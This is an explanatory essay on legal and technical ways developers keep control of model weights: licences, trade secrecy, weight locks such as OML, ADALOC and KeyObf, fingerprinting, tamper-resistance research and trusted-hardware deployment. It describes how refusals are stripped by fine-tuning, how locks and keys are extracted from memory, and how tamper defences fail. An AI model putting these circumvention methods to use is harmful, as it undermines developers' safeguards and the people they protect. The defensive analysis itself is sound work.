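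A Beijing court has protected a model under unfair competition law rather than copyright. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had trained a filter that turns faces into cartoon characters, using pictures that artists drew for the purpose. A rival app, B612, launched a similar filter. The court found the two models' structure and numerical data nearly identical, and B612's operator could not show any substantial difference. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court ruled for Douyin because the operator had taken the benefit of Douyin's investment without permission. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) lists the dispute among China's typical cases, so other Chinese courts may well follow it. A developer can bring this claim without a contract, but only against a competitor, so it would not help against a hobbyist.

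American developers can't easily copy this approach. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name, and it can do so even when copyright does not protect the material. The federal appeals court in New York has thrown out such a contract claim, over song lyrics that the claimant did not own, but the one in Chicago generally lets contracts stand.

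Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, to survive legal challenges more often than bans on copying or modifying a model, which closely resemble the rights copyright would give. A developer would therefore find a clause against fine-tuning or passing on a copy harder to enforce than one against disinformation.

### Secrets and locks

Trade secrecy suits weights better, because it doesn't matter who or what produced them. Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Chambers counts encryption, access limits and confidentiality agreements among such measures. A developer can therefore give a customer a copy without losing the secret, as long as the customer has a duty to keep it confidential. Mistral's clause is meant to create that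 duty.

Trade secret law can also make someone who signed nothing liable, if they get the secret from a person who was bound to keep it and they know or have reason to know this. But it does not stop anyone from developing the same thing independently or reverse engineering a product they obtained lawfully. A customer who extracts readable weights from an encrypted copy might claim that this was lawful reverse engineering. The contract could forbid reverse engineering, although Henderson and Lemley suspect that a ban in boilerplate terms would raise preemption problems.

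A developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download has no trade secret in them, whatever its licence requires. A developer can also lose the secret when someone else posts the weights. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished code for unscrambling DVDs, because the code had spread so widely by the time the association asked for the order that it was probably no longer secret.

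Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may give some help to a developer that puts a lock on its weights. It forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools for doing so. For measures that only restrict copying or other uses, it forbids only the tools. Published weights have no access control to break. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's trained refusals, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention, which counts against any claim by developers that refusals are an access control.

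Encryption is a much better candidate, but the statute protects access to copyrighted works, so it does not cover encryption of the weights alone if weights are not copyrightable. As a precaution, the developer could encrypt its own software together with the weights, so that anyone who breaks the encryption also gains access to a work that copyright covers. A court might treat this as a pretext if the software is trivial.

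The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies when an outsider breaks into a developer's servers and takes the weights. It probably doesn't apply to a customer who strips safeguards from a copy on their own machine. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing something one was allowed to access doesn't violate the Act, and Henderson and Lemley classify removing a model's safeguards as this kind of misuse. Some other scholars disagree.

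The table shows how these instruments apply to each of the seven powers under American law. The copyright column applies only if a court accepts copyright in weights, which none has yet done.

| Power | Contract, against the customer | Copyright, against anyone | Trade secrecy, against those who know or should know | Section 1201, against lock-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Can require deletion | Covers making new copies | Covers wrongful acquisition | No |
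| Read | Can forbid | No | Covers reading by improper means | Yes, if the lock guards a copyrighted work |
| Run | Can forbid or limit | Probably, since loading a file copies it into memory | Covers unauthorised use | No |
| Change | Can forbid, with a risk of preemption | Yes | Covers unauthorised use | No |
| Pass on | Can forbid, with a risk of preemption | Yes, unless the holder owns the copy | Yes, until publication | Covers only tools for breaking the lock |
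| Shut off | Can oblige the customer to stop | By court order | By court order | No |
| Approve new versions | Can oblige the customer to accept or refuse them | Only by forbidding changes | No | No |

In the row on shutting off, the developer always depends on the holder to stop the machine or delete the file, even with a perfect contract and a court order.

### A customer who paid once for a copy to keep

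The exception in the copyright column, "unless the holder owns the copy", comes from an old rule that someone who buys a copy of a book can resell it without the publisher's permission. Software companies avoid the rule by licensing copies instead of selling them, and American and European courts disagree about how far licensing lets them do this.

Timothy Vernor sold second-hand copies of AutoCAD, a drafting program, on eBay. He had bought some of them from an architecture firm whose licence from Autodesk did not allow it to pass them on. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the firm had never owned its copies, so it could not make Vernor their owner. The court ruled that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright owner calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on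 use.

In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who pays a fee reflecting the value of a copy of software, and may use it for an unlimited period, has bought that copy, even if the contract calls the deal a licence. UsedSoft resold licences for Oracle's database software, which customers had downloaded under terms that forbade transfer. Oracle could not use its copyright to stop the resale, but a customer who resold had to make their own copy unusable at the time. The Court recognised that this would be hard to check, and suggested that companies use technical measures such as product keys.

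Suppose a customer pays a developer once for a model to keep on its own servers. Under *Vernor*, if the terms restrict transfer and use, the customer is a licensee and can't resell the copy, and the single payment makes little difference. Under *UsedSoft*, the customer could resell the model if it deleted its own copy. It still wouldn't have a right to fine-tune the model, because a sale uses up only the developer's right to control distribution of that copy, and adapting a program is a separate right. A developer that charges by the month, as Black Forest Labs does, mostly avoids *UsedSoft* because its customers never get a copy for an unlimited period.

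Both rulings depend on the copy being a copyrighted program, and weights may be neither copyrighted nor a program. The EU Court refused in 2019 to extend the *UsedSoft* approach to e-books, and it might treat weights more like an e-book than a database system. If weights aren't protected by copyright, it matters much less whether the copy was sold or licensed. The customer can do anything it hasn't agreed not to do, and someone who buys the copy from the customer has made no agreement with the developer.

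### A fine-tuned copy changes hands

Suppose an American marketing firm pays for a readable copy of a model. The contract forbids fine-tuning and transfer and requires the firm to keep the weights confidential. The firm fine-tunes the model anyway to remove its refusals, then gives the result to a start-up.

The developer has a strong case against the firm. It can terminate the licence and sue for breach of contract. The firm might argue that copyright law preempts the bans on fine-tuning and transfer, but that argument is weaker against the promise of confidentiality. The firm also misappropriated a trade secret by handing over the weights. A court could order the firm to stop using both versions, delete them and name everyone who received a copy. Damages for the trade secret claim could include the developer's losses and the firm's gains, and a judge could add up to twice that amount if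 the firm acted wilfully and maliciously. The hacking and lock-breaking statutes don't help the developer, because the firm had permission to read the file and didn't break a lock.

The start-up made no contract, so the developer's case against it depends almost entirely on what it knew. If the firm told the start-up where the model came from, or the circumstances made this obvious, the developer can sue for misappropriation and ask for the same orders to stop and delete. In extraordinary cases, a federal judge can have the machines seized without warning to keep a secret from spreading. If the start-up encouraged the breach, the developer could also sue for interference with the contract, though that claim may also be preempted.

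An innocent start-up is much harder to stop, because it may have been told that the model was the firm's own work. Once the developer writes to explain, the start-up can't plead ignorance, but if someone has posted the file publicly by then, there may be no secret left. Copyright would solve the problem, because infringement does not depend on what the copier knew.

Courts do not grant any of these orders automatically. American judges grant a permanent injunction only if, among other things, money would not be an adequate remedy. The developer also has to prove that the start-up's model came from the developer's. The Beijing court established this by comparing the two models' weights, which requires access to the defendant's file. Under a free licence such as MiniMax's, even a developer that wins may struggle to show any financial loss.

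An American injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the model last month. Nor can a court name a defendant whom nobody has identified. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain models that people can copy across borders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats access to the weights as a more pressing concern than licence terms, which are often hard to enforce.

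In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of the first version of LLaMA to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, using BitTorrent, which lets users download files from each other's computers. In March Meta sent a copyright notice, which Henderson and Lemley cite, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta didn't have to prove that copyright covers weights, because sites usually remove material when they receive a notice, to avoid liability. GitHub took down a page that helped people download the model, but the copies people already had still worked.

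## Locks built into the weights

Meta could not stop people from using the copies of LLaMA they had already downloaded, because the files worked without Meta's cooperation. A developer could try to keep control by building a lock into the weights. The holder would have an ordinary file on an ordinary computer and could read every number in it, but would get good answers only with the developer's permission.

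Cheng and colleagues formalized this idea in *OML*, which stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. A loyal model enforces its owner's policies before it answers. Nobody has built a practical lock that meets their full definition, but the definition makes it easier to see where existing locks fall short.

### A permission for every input

Suppose a holder wants the locked model to respond to an input x. The holder computes h(x), a code that stands for the input, and sends it to the developer. If the developer approves, it uses its secret key, k_own, to compute a permission token:

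p_x = σ(h(x), k_own)

The holder of the locked model, M_oml, sends the developer h(x), a code computed from the input x. The developer returns a token, p_x, made with σ, a function that works much like a digital signature. The holder then runs M_oml on x and p_x together. Each token works for only one input, so the developer can charge for each answer or stop issuing tokens to a customer who misbehaves. The code can also conceal the input, which would let a hospital use the model without revealing a patient's records. But a developer that sees only the code can't judge what a request is for, so it can't refuse harmful ones.

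The lock has to meet two conditions. Let M be the original model and d a measure of the distance between two answers.

- Fidelity: with the right token, d(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
- Protection: with any invalid token p, d(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.

A customer with permission gets almost exactly the original model's answer, and anyone else gets a noticeably worse one. Cheng and colleagues also limit how much the lock may slow the model down.

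These conditions describe an unaltered file, but a holder with white-box access can alter it. Cheng and colleagues therefore define security through two games. In both, the attacker receives M_oml with all its weights visible and may obtain valid tokens for N inputs. In the extraction game, the attacker must produce a separate model that needs no tokens. A referee draws a new input, and the attacker wins if the separate model's answer is within ε_utility of the original's. In the forgery game, the attacker leaves the lock in place, sees a new input, and must invent a token that makes the locked model answer it well. A lock is secure if no attacker with a given amount of time and a given N can win either game with more than a small, stated probability.

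A plain permission check does well in the forgery game because digital signatures are very hard to forge. It loses the extraction game immediately, however strong the signature, because the attacker can delete the check and hand over the model without it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the developer has to entangle the check with the model's computation, so that removing the check would destroy what the model has learned.

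### Three theorems about what is possible

Their first theorem shows that no lock is perfectly secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens can collect enough answers to reconstruct the model's behaviour. A developer can only hope to make this too slow or expensive.

The second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a lock that passes both games exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model in question and the tokens can't be forged. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers published a construction based on well-founded assumptions in 2021, but Cheng and colleagues treat indistinguishability obfuscation as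 an ideal that developers have to approximate by other means. They expect the full version of OML to take years of research, and compare it to practical homomorphic encryption, which has taken decades.

The available approximations are either weak or slow. Ordinary code obfuscation adds almost no running time, but it has no proof of security, and a determined engineer can reverse it. With homomorphic encryption, the holder would compute on encrypted weights and only the developer could decrypt the answers. This is provably secure, but Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so a one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but a large language model has thousands of times more.

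The third theorem applies to any lock, because it concerns the answers that the developer has authorised. Suppose an attacker collects N random inputs with their correct answers and fits a new model of the same type to them. The attacker will probably succeed if

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

ε is the largest average squared error that the attacker will tolerate in the copy, and δ is the probability that the copy's error exceeds ε. The letter d now stands for the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the type of model is and, for neural networks, generally grows with the number of weights. C is an unspecified constant, so the formula shows how N scales but doesn't give an actual number of answers.

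Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of answers. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05, for instance, 1/ε² rises from 100 to 400. Greater certainty requires relatively few extra answers. Cutting the probability of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds less than 5 to d, which would already be enormous for a large model.

Cheng and colleagues infer that a developer has to cap the number of tokens it issues, with a limit of the same form. Staying under the cap doesn't guarantee safety, because the theorem gives the number of answers that is enough for an attacker who learns only from random examples. Someone with the locked file can also study its weights and choose the inputs, and may need far fewer answers. Several customers could also pool their answers to get around the cap. The cap is commercially awkward too, since the best customers ask the most questions.

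Distillation, which means copying a model by training on its outputs, doesn't require possession of the weights. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, in September 2026 three American security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". A lock on the file can't prevent this, because the model must still give authorised users good answers, which they can use to train a copy.

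### Fingerprints that reveal unauthorised use

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues actually built, helps a developer catch companies that run the model without reporting it, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Before release, the developer fine-tunes the model to give particular responses to a set of secret inputs. Each input-response pair is a fingerprint. The model behaves normally on all other inputs.

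A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to obtain a permission for every query. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and send the company's service some of the secret inputs. If the service gives the secret response without a matching permission on record, the company has broken the licence and loses some of its deposit. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security".

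If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the probability that at least one of n independent fingerprints exposes it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 50 fingerprints, the chance of catching a company that hides 10% of its queries is 99.5%. If it hides only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%, and inspectors would need several hundred fingerprints to be confident. Cheng and colleagues could embed around 1,000 fingerprints in a model with about 7 billion weights with almost no loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned fingerprinted models on ordinary data, as an honest company might, models with up to 2,000 fingerprints generally kept at least half of them.

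All of this works only if inspectors can query the service and the company has paid a deposit. Inspectors can't query a copy that someone downloads and runs privately, and that person has paid no deposit but still gets answers of full quality. Fingerprints do not give the developer any of the seven powers over that copy.

Fingerprints can still be useful as evidence. In the earlier example of a start-up that received a fine-tuned model from a marketing firm, the developer had to prove where the model came from. If the start-up offers the model to the public, the developer could use a surviving fingerprint to prove this without access to the start-up's file. If a court orders access, the developer could use other methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and techniques that reconstruct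 a family tree of models from their weights alone. Some other watermarks are much less useful, because they depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text, and a holder can replace that software.

### Weights that need a key

A developer can also withhold some of the weights that the model needs to work, distribute the rest, and give the missing weights only to authorised users. The missing weights serve as a key, although they are part of the model and not an encryption key.

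*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock of this kind called ADALOC. For each neuron in a layer, it adds up the absolute values of the weights. It records the positions and weights of the 5% of neurons with the largest totals as the key, then sets those weights to zero in the distributed file. An authorised machine unlocks the model by writing the original weights back.

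Earlier locks tended to stop working when somebody fine-tuned the model. Wang and colleagues locked ResNet-152, an image classifier with roughly 60 million weights, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing gives 1% accuracy. With three earlier locks, the fine-tuned model scored between 76% and 87% without the key. ADALOC avoids this problem by fine-tuning only the weights in the key and freezing the other 95%. With ADALOC, the fine-tuned model scored 88.88% with the key and 1.02% without it. The developer can also update every customer's model by sending a new key instead of the whole file.

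The table gives several models' accuracy with and without the key, along with the accuracy of guessing. CoreLocker is the best of the three earlier locks.

| Lock and model | Task | With the key | Without the key | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreLocker, ResNet-152 after adaptation | Photographs, 100 classes | 87.35% | 76.26% | 1% |
| ADALOC, ResNet-152 after adaptation | Photographs, 100 classes | 88.88% | 1.02% | 1% |
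| ADALOC, Vision Transformer | Photographs, 100 classes | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% |
| ADALOC, BERT (a language model) | News articles, 4 classes | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% |

Restricting fine-tuning to 5% of the neurons sometimes reduces accuracy. On a test of sentiment in tweets, the language model DeBERTa reached 66.2% this way, compared with 74.5% with full fine-tuning. But ADALOC matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on most of the image tasks.

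Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the locked models by retraining them without the key, using up to 20% of the original task's data. The best result was 6.1% on CIFAR-100 and 28.3% on a ten-class set of clothing pictures, so the repaired models were still of little use. But a serious attacker might have more data, and the tests did not include an attacker who exploits knowledge of how ADALOC chooses the key. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they acknowledge that a model that generates text may spread its abilities over more of its weights, which could make the key less reliable.

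ADALOC is meant to stop a thief who gets the locked file without the key. A paying customer needs the missing weights in memory to run the model, and on an ordinary computer the customer can read them there and save a complete copy. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the key in a trusted execution environment. The environments they have in mind typically offer about 10 megabytes of secure memory, enough for 5 million numbers at two bytes each. With a key made up of 5% of the weights, that would be enough for a model with about 100 million weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so its key would contain 140 billion numbers.

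Encrypting the whole file would protect it from a thief at least as well as ADALOC does, since ADALOC leaves 95% of the weights exposed. ADALOC's advantage is that the hardware has much less to protect.

### A key that corrects the arithmetic

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, withhold far fewer numbers. Their scheme, KeyObf, multiplies one layer's weights by a factor α, which shrinks the layer's output. A later layer must multiply by 1/α to correct this. KeyObf splits the correction into two factors, puts one in the model and withholds the other. For example, if α is 0.2, the later layer must multiply by 5, so the developer could put 0.25 in the model and withhold 20. Without the withheld factor, the signal is one-twentieth of its correct size. Several such errors across the model make the final answer useless.

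Each user gets a personal key and an encrypted credential containing the withheld factors. The developer can add users without changing the model. KeyObf also makes the model harder to study by giving its operations random names, adding connections that do nothing, and moving the weights into the program that runs it.

Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six small image classifiers, including ResNet56, which has fewer than a million weights. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.39% before locking and 71.38% afterwards with the right key. Locking increased average running time by 88%, from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds. Almost all of the increase came from the disguises, since adding the key to an otherwise identical version increased the time by only 0.33%.

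Song and colleagues compared KeyObf with a version that checked the user's credential but stored all its correction factors in the model. Neither version ran without a credential. When the researchers bypassed the check, the simpler version worked normally, while KeyObf produced invalid output because it still lacked the withheld factors. This result supports what Cheng and colleagues said about plain permission checks.

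The protection depends heavily on the number of factors. With ten, an automated search recovered at least 90% of the model's original accuracy in all three trials, using 100 labelled pictures and at most 2,000 guesses. With 88 or more, no trial succeeded within that limit. These results are weak evidence of how well the protection would withstand an attacker who has a larger budget or who calculates the factors from the weights instead of guessing. Song and colleagues also found that an existing analysis tool could extract 48.9% of the weights from the running program.

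Like ADALOC, KeyObf offers little protection against a dishonest customer. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users follow the rules and don't share their keys. Every customer's credential contains the same withheld factors, which the program decrypts on the customer's device. A customer who copies them out of memory could therefore unlock everybody's copy, including stolen ones. Song and colleagues leave key revocation to future work, but revoking one customer's key would not help once the factors were public.

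A customer with a valid key and full access to the machine would win Cheng and colleagues' extraction game against both locks. Each lock relies on one secret that unlocks every input, rather than a separate permission for each input, and running the model exposes that secret.

A developer could instead keep part of the model on its own server. In this split deployment, the customer's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the others, so the customer depends on the developer for every answer, much as OML intends. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would need to withhold. Splitting a language model would also slow it down, because the two machines have to exchange data for each piece of text it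 generates. And the customer could not run the model offline, which may have been why it wanted a copy.

### Letting people use a model but not retrain it

A developer that publishes its weights has no key to withhold, but it may still want to prevent fine-tuning that makes the model helpful for something dangerous. Researchers call a model's ability to withstand such fine-tuning "tamper resistance" and often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights.

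Defences against tampering have often done worse in independent tests than their inventors claimed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, inventors often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences tested by other researchers lasted only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure for methods meant to make a finished model unlearn something.

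In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a different approach and tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They removed biology documents that could help someone cause harm from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The full filtering process, which used a second program to check suspicious documents, took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

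The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subject. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as was withstood by the defences O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models.

That is still far less than it takes to build a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text could be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, but it isn't clear how much harder.

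Filtering also works only for some kinds of behaviour. It seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of technical knowledge. It does not give lasting protection to a simple tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, and it may not suit a subject such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, was ineffective. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence helped with this, but none of their defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied dangerous information in the prompt.

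The result is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's ignorance of a subject does not by itself guarantee that it will be slow to learn it. In 293-step experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models, they also found that the filtered model's advantage could largely disappear without any change in its initial behaviour. These experiments don't directly repeat the 10,000-step test, but they make it unsafe to treat the 10,000-step figure as a property of filtered models in general.

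### Newer defences and broader tests

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method for defending finished models. It repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to remain safe despite it. Earlier methods simulated short attacks because longer ones took too much computation. PATCHER can simulate long attacks because it reuses the result of each one for many rounds of defence.

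In the main tests, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER did better than the alternatives, by a margin that depended on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. The 67.5% reduction reported in the abstract comes from the first dataset. TAR, an earlier defence designed to resist tampering, did worse than ordinary safety training on every dataset.

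The broadest independent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out before PATCHER and did not include it. *TamperBench* subjected 21 open models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, and tried many settings for each. It scored harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including the five with defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74. *TamperBench* tested whether models go on refusing harmful requests, so its results don't show whether filtering out knowledge works.

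Some of these failures may be unavoidable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) establishes fundamental limits on defences that slow fine-tuning, and suggests that researchers look at cryptographic methods or changes to the model's architecture. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, still lists tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem. It advises developers to assess the range of models that others could make from a release, as well as the version they publish.

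Even a perfect defence of this kind would not enforce a licence that bans all fine-tuning, because researchers want to block harmful changes while leaving people free to adapt a model for ordinary purposes. The PATCHER tests count successful ordinary fine-tuning in the method's favour. Such a defence would not stop a company from retraining a published model to write better advertisements.

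## Sealing the weights in trusted hardware

A paying customer can defeat a lock inside the weights because the secret that opens it ends up in memory the customer can read. Trusted hardware prevents the customer from reading that memory. The customer stores an encrypted copy of the weights and runs it on their own machine, but the decrypted weights exist only inside a trusted execution environment, so the customer never has white-box access to them.

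NVIDIA has published a reference architecture (a tested design for other companies to follow) for installing closed models in customers' buildings. NVIDIA says the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". That claim depends on a series of steps, most of which require one party to trust another.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The table lists the steps in order. The key server is the machine that checks attestations and hands out keys.

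| Step | Who decides | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights and write the release policy | Developer | Its own staff, who handle the key |
| Ship the file | Developer | Nobody, while the key stays secret |
| Start the approved software | Developer chooses it, holder starts it | Holder trusts the developer's software with its data |
| Sign the attestations | Chip makers, who fixed how the chips do this | Both sides trust the chip makers |
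| Check them against the policy | Whoever runs the key server, under the developer's policy | Developer trusts that operator, unless it runs the server itself |
| Release the key into protected memory | The same operator | Developer trusts the hardware to keep the key in |
| Run the model | Holder, within the limits of the software | Developer trusts the hardware and its own code |
| Renew the key or let it expire | Developer | Holder trusts the developer to go on renewing |

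A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. If the developer encrypts that file with AES-256, a standard cipher, the key is 32 bytes. The developer can let the encrypted file go anywhere, by download or on a drive, as long as it guards the key.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for doing this. It extends Safetensors, a popular format for publishing models. A large model's weights are stored in several hundred tables of numbers, called tensors. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor under its own random key, then encrypts all of those keys under one master key, which is the 32-byte secret in the example. This added only 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion weights in 707 tensors.

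The header at the front of the file stays readable so that ordinary software can index the contents. Anyone with the file can therefore see each tensor's name and shape, which reveals a good deal about the model's architecture but not the encrypted values. A digital signature protects the header from tampering.

The header also contains two sets of rules, local and remote, about who may open the file. Both are written in Rego, a language for access policies that NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also uses for key release. The program that loads the model on the holder's machine checks the local rules, and the key server checks the remote ones. A holder could presumably edit the loading program to skip the local rules, but the remote rules are much harder to avoid if somebody else runs the key server.

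CryptoTensors protects a model from thieves, but on its own it can't stop a customer from copying the weights. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker without the keys. Their program keeps each decrypted tensor in memory, where a customer with a valid key and an ordinary computer could copy it. So before releasing a key, the developer needs to know what kind of machine will receive it and what software that machine is running.

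The developer settles the second point by supplying the software. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the developer builds a disk image that contains little more than the program for running the model and has remote login turned off. The holder runs this image as a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host machine can't read. As the image starts, the hardware computes measurements, which are short numbers derived from the software it is loading. If anyone changes a driver or a relevant setting, the measurements change, and the key server withholds the key until the developer approves the new ones.

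The holder therefore runs software on its own premises that it didn't write and can't inspect while it runs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the design offers no protection against a malicious image from the developer, and that some deployments may call for source-code review or an outside audit. The holder's one strong defence of its own is control of the network, which lets it decide who can send requests to the model and where the answers go.

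The next step is attestation, in which the verifying software sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The machine replies with the measurements and signed evidence from the CPU and GPU about their hardware, firmware and security settings. The whole reply is tied to the nonce, so nobody can record a good reply and replay it later. A chain of certificates links the signatures to the chip makers. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists unexpected firmware, disabled security features and an unapproved GPU state as grounds for refusal.

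Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a working version in which the secret was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. Their system ran on Intel processors without a GPU. The adapter's owner and the customer each checked the machine separately before the owner sent its key and the customer sent its data. When the researchers altered the application or the start-up settings, the system did not release the secrets.

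Li and colleagues' strict policy also refused the unaltered system, because the cloud platform they used reported that its security version was out of date. They then wrote a second policy that accepted this status. A commercial developer would often face the same choice between refusing a key to a paying customer whose machines are behind on updates and releasing it to hardware with flaws that the manufacturer may already have fixed.

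If the checks succeed, the key server sends the key over a secure channel that ends inside the protected memory, where software decrypts the weights. In NVIDIA's flow, the developer loads its keys and release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. The customer can then restart the model when its internet connection is down, but the developer relies on whoever administers that system, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design doesn't cover. A developer that wants to be able to refuse to release the key later would do better to run the key server itself.

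While the model runs, the holder's technicians can see whether it is healthy, how busy it is and why an attestation failed, but not the weights or the keys. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows technicians emergency access to restore a broken service, but only by restarting or replacing the virtual machine. If the repair changes any measured component, the model stays locked until the developer reviews and approves the change.

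### Gemini in a customer's building

Google Cloud sells a packaged version of this arrangement called Gemini on GDC connected API. GDC is Google Distributed Cloud, its range of systems for customers' own sites. The customer buys a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, built exactly to Google's specification, and gives Google the machine's identification numbers. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines. The only model listed as supported is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025.

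The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service that supports attestation, and has to give Google the credentials to access it. So a bank that installs Gemini on its own premises still depends on Google and Intel for every attestation.

The server has to stay online because it exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google to show that it is still running the approved software. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. The customer can't override this, and Google Cloud tells customers to contact their Google representative about attestation failures. Google could presumably end a customer's use by no longer answering the heartbeat. The copy would then stop in about half an hour, and the customer couldn't keep it running without breaking the hardware's protection.

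Google also keeps much of the control over new versions. When Gemini launched on GDC in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform had "zero-touch updates", which customers don't have to install themselves. It also had confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA has since announced a preview of Gemini on its newer Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, in which customers' prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. The mention of fine-tuning data suggests that a customer may be able to adapt a sealed model without reading either the original weights or the new ones. The developer would decide what kinds of adaptation its software allows.

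Other closed models are available on similar terms. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use its hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

A heartbeat is impossible on an air-gapped site, but Gemini is available there too, through resellers such as Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers it both connected and fully isolated. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, says the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud is authorised for the US government's Secret and Top Secret missions. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says staff install it by downloading the software elsewhere and carrying it in on a portable drive. They then compute a checksum, a number that shows whether the files changed on the way.

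An isolated site can still perform attestation if it has its own key server and somebody has loaded the approved values in advance. The hardware then protects the weights from the site's administrators just as well as on a connected site. But the developer has already given its permission and can limit that permission only by making it expire.

### Leases of one day and ninety days

A decryption key doesn't expire, so a key lease has to be enforced by the software that uses the key. The developer writes that software and can program it to stop the model and erase the key and weights from memory when the lease runs out. The holder can't remove this rule, because the altered software would produce different measurements and the key server would not send it the key.

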